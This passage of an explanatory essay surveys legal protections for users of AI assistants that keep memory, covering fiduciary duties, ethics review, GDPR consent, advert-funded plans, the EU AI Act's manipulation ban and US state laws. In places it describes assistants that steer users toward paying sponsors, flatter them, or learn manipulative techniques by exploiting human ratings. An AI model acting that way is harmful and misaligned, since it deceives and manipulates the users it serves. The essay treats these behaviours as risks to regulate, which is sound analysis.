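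Unlike Castro's approach, this one doesn't require anyone to prove harm. Genasci Smith and colleagues draw a comparison with lawyers, who breach their duty of loyalty if they trade shares using a client's secrets, even if the client loses nothing. But they apply their proposal only to agents that act on a user's behalf, and want to start with fields such as finance and healthcare. It would cover an assistant that books Joan's train, but probably not one that advises her about her brother.

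Khan and Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, object that such duties would leave companies' business model in place. They doubt that a duty of loyalty can do much about companies that dominate their markets and make money by watching people, and they fear that lawmakers would adopt the idea instead of stronger regulation. They also argue, in a passage quoted in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), that the duties could conflict with directors' duties to shareholders. This argument seems weaker, because directors already have to make their companies obey laws that cost shareholders money. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that healthcare and finance companies manage similar conflicts.

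A duty of loyalty would also be hard to apply in Joan's case, because it works best against a provider that is serving somebody else. A court could decide whether an assistant recommended a worse hotel because the hotel paid. It would struggle to decide whether encouraging Joan to stop lending money was in her best interests, since her family might disagree about that for years.

Marks writes in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that Balkin's proposal shaped academic debate but never took hold in law, though Marks doesn't think the basic idea was wrong. He also discusses a newer proposal by Ian Ayres and Balkin to treat AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and judge them by objective standards. This would help in a case like Joan's, where nobody planned the influence, because a court could ask what a careful adviser would have done without considering intent.

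### Outside review and bans

Solove complains in TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* that AI companies run large experiments on people with less care than scientists give to laboratory rats. Medical researchers need outside permission to experiment on people. US federal rules require an ethics committee to have at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. Before a study begins, the committee checks that the risks are as low as reasonably possible, that the expected benefits justify them, and that participants will get a proper explanation. It can also stop a study already under way. Sreenivasan relies on this kind of check when he argues that valid consent doesn't require comprehension.

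Technology companies can often run experiments without review by such a committee. In January 2012, Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week to see whether their own posts would change, and they changed very slightly. When Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014, they wrote that users' agreement to Facebook's data policy counted as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them had worked on the study, had decided that its ethics committee didn't need to review it, because Facebook had run the experiment. The federal rules didn't apply to Facebook, a private company using its own money. The journal later published a statement of concern.

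A provider would be doing something similar if it gave half its users a warmer assistant to see whether they came back more often. An outside reviewer could examine the plan beforehand, and could later compare the assistant's answers to the same question with and without its notes on a user. That comparison is the best evidence of whether Joan's profile changes the advice she gets, and she can't easily make it herself.

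Ethics committees could review AI assistants, but they usually approve a fixed plan, and providers update their assistants often. Reviewers paid by the company may also hesitate to refuse approval, a concern people already have about commercial ethics committees in medicine. The most serious objection is that a committee with power over an assistant's opinions would itself influence millions of people. It would be safer for reviewers to examine only methods, such as hidden sponsorship or training a model to keep people talking, and not the assistant's views on subjects such as family loans.

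Bans go further and don't depend on users understanding anything. Solove notes that people may agree to become firefighters but can't agree to let a manufacturer sell them dangerously flammable products. However, a ban also stops people who would have benefited from the practice. A ban on inferring users' moods would prevent some manipulation, but it might also prevent an assistant from noticing that someone was suicidal. Bans therefore make most sense for practices that almost nobody would knowingly accept, such as choosing adverts based on what people tell an app about their depression.

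### What European law means by consent

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The company must be able to prove it has consent. The person may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make the earlier use of their data unlawful.

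The European Data Protection Board, which includes the EU's national regulators, illustrated these rules with examples in 2020. In one, a festival lets customers use its ticket website to consent to marketing but makes them phone a call centre in office hours to withdraw, which breaks the rules. In another, a lifestyle app gets a user's permission to use her phone's motion sensor, which the app doesn't need, and works less well after she withdraws permission. In the Board's view, her consent was never valid because she couldn't withdraw it without a penalty.

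An assistant that asks in a pop-up for permission to use memory, but hides the off switch several menus deep, might also fail the requirement that consent be as easy to withdraw as to give. The GDPR also gives Joan a right to have the data erased if she withdraws her consent and the company has no other lawful reason to keep it. That right doesn't help her with changes in her opinions, because the law deals with the processing of data.

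A company can also avoid asking for consent. The GDPR lists six legal bases for using personal data, of which consent is one. The two others that matter most for assistants allow a company to use data when this is necessary to carry out a contract with the user, or when the company has a legitimate interest that her rights and interests don't outweigh. If the company relies on legitimate interests, she has no consent to withdraw, but she can object for reasons to do with her own situation. The company may continue if it has compelling grounds, unless she is objecting to direct marketing, in which case it must stop.

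Google relies on consent for Gemini's Memory in Europe, while OpenAI relies on other legal bases for similar features. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* reports that OpenAI's European policy of June 2026 gave Memory as an example of personalisation based on the company's contract with users and its legitimate interests. So if one person in Berlin turned off Memory in Gemini and another turned off much the same feature in ChatGPT, only the Gemini user would be withdrawing consent in the legal sense.

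EU case law casts some doubt on the contract basis. In a 2023 case about Meta, Facebook's owner, the EU's Court of Justice said that personalised content, though useful to users, did not appear necessary for providing a social network. A user could make a similar argument about ChatGPT's memory, since ChatGPT works without it. OpenAI has a better argument when the user has asked ChatGPT to remember something.

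Health data and other special categories of data need an additional justification, often explicit consent. A legitimate interest isn't enough. In a 2022 case, the court held that these protections also cover information that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, such as a partner's name that reveals someone's sexual orientation. This matters for notes like those Dash and colleagues found, because a company may have an adequate basis for remembering Joan's favourite recipes but not for keeping an inference about her mental health.

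### Paying to avoid adverts

OpenAI's terms for its European users show that one service can use many legal bases. The table summarises OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which the company last revised in August, when it was about to introduce adverts in 31 European countries.

| What OpenAI does | Its stated legal basis | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a message | Contract | Delete the chat or stop using the service |
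| Personalises the service | Contract, such as when following her instructions; otherwise mainly legitimate interests | Change the settings or object |
| Personalises adverts on the Free and Go plans | Consent | Refuse, or withdraw later |
| Shows generic adverts based on the current chat | Legitimate interests | Object, pay for a plan without adverts, or accept a more limited free plan |
| Measures how adverts perform | Legitimate interests | Object |
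| Trains models on users' chats | Legitimate interests | Turn training off |

Consent is the basis for only one row, the use most likely to worry people. If someone consents, OpenAI may also use information that advertisers send it, such as a record of what she bought, to personalise her adverts. Cornelißen points out that the policy is the company's own account of its legal position, and that no regulator or court has approved it.

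In late 2023, Meta gave European users of Facebook and Instagram a harsher version of this choice, telling them to accept personalised adverts or pay a monthly fee. Earlier that year, the EU court had ruled that users must be free to refuse such uses of their data without giving up the service, and that a company could offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". In April 2024, the European Data Protection Board concluded that large platforms would not, in most cases, obtain valid consent if they offered only those two choices, and urged them to consider a free version with less intrusive adverts. A year later, the European Commission fined Meta 200 million euros over the same choice under a separate law on digital markets.

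OpenAI's arrangement is easier to defend, because a free user who refuses personalised adverts can keep the service and see generic ones. But even the generic adverts depend on the current chat, which may be far more revealing than a page someone is reading. Debt isn't among OpenAI's examples of conversations that it keeps free of adverts, and the company accepts some advertisers that sell financial services. A free user who asked how to help a brother with his loans might see an advert for a loan, without having consented to anything.

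She can avoid this by paying or choosing the more limited free plan, which may leave out image generation and deep research. The regulators' lifestyle app example suggests that losing features can make consent invalid, but it doesn't directly apply here because OpenAI doesn't rely on her consent for generic adverts. If she objected to the adverts as direct marketing, a regulator or court might have to decide whether they were.

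The burden falls more heavily on people with little money. Someone who can afford a subscription keeps her chats out of the advertising system without losing any features, while someone who can't must choose between adverts and a weaker assistant. The second person's choice is still voluntary if the free service with adverts is reasonable, but the subscriber has better options.

### Influence that no one may agree to

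Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that materially distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously reduces a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else. A similar ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

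A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The user's agreement doesn't make a banned system lawful. The Act's preamble exempts medical treatment, such as psychological therapy, that follows the law and medical standards, for example by obtaining the patient's explicit consent. It also exempts ordinary advertising that complies with other laws.

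Unlike Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation, the ban can apply to a system that distorts behaviour without being intended to. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone planning it, including by exploiting the human ratings that developers use to improve it. A flattering assistant could therefore fall under the ban in principle.

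The ban probably doesn't cover Joan's case. She would have to show that the assistant used a manipulative or deceptive technique, and a sympathetic tone may not count as one. She would also have to show that it changed her decision and that the harm was significant. A quarrel between an adult brother and sister might not count as significant harm. The ban is more likely to cover an assistant that hid a sponsor and steered a vulnerable person into ruinous debt.

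### Laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. According to Solove, most data collection there depends on "notice and choice", where a company posts a policy and people count as agreeing if they keep using the service. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including broken privacy promises. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, its 2024 cases against AI companies mostly concerned exaggerated advertising, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer". They think the FTC's wider powers against unfair practices could also cover an agent that favours its maker, but nobody yet knows how the agency would treat one.

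Congress had not passed a comprehensive law on AI agents by August 2026. In June, Senator Mark Warner circulated a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which would require agent providers to register with the FTC and prohibit agents from benefiting their providers to a user's detriment. That prohibition is close to a duty of loyalty. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect.

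Most of the state rules that matter here are therefore narrower.

| State | In force since | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | March 2024 | A company needs consent to collect health data beyond what the service requires; the data include health conclusions that software draws from other information |
| Utah | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots may not use what a person types to choose or tailor adverts, except for the chatbot itself |
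| Illinois | August 2025 | Companies may not offer therapy by AI; licensed professionals may use AI for supporting tasks |
| New York | November 2025 | AI companions must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly remind users that they are not human |
| California | January 2026 | Companion chatbots must have a plan for suicidal users and tell people that they are AI if this could be unclear |

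Only the first two directly restrict what a company may do with a user's information. The others deal mainly with therapy, disclosure and emergencies. Joan wouldn't learn how the assistant uses her notes from a reminder that she is talking to software.

It is unclear whether the companion laws cover general assistants. New York's definition covers systems designed to simulate a human relationship by retaining information from earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Memory alone isn't enough, but an assistant that asked Joan how she was feeling about her brother would come closer. California's definition depends partly on whether a system can sustain a relationship over many conversations, and excludes bots used only for certain practical purposes, such as customer service.

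Several states have also begun to protect neural data, which come from measuring the brain or nerves. Colorado and California added them to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws would matter for a headset that reads brain activity, but not much for a chatbot. California's definition excludes information inferred from "nonneural information", so it would not cover a conclusion about Joan's mood drawn from nine months of messages. However, California does treat inferences used to build a profile as personal information, and residents can ask to see them.

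State protections may also change. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.

Legal protection for a note about Joan's poor sleep therefore depends on who holds it and where she lives. Federal medical privacy rules would usually protect it if she told her American doctor, but usually not if she told a general assistant. In Washington state, the assistant's provider might need her consent to collect it for some purposes, and she could sue over a violation. In a state without a privacy law of its own, she would depend mostly on the provider's promises and the FTC's willingness to enforce them.
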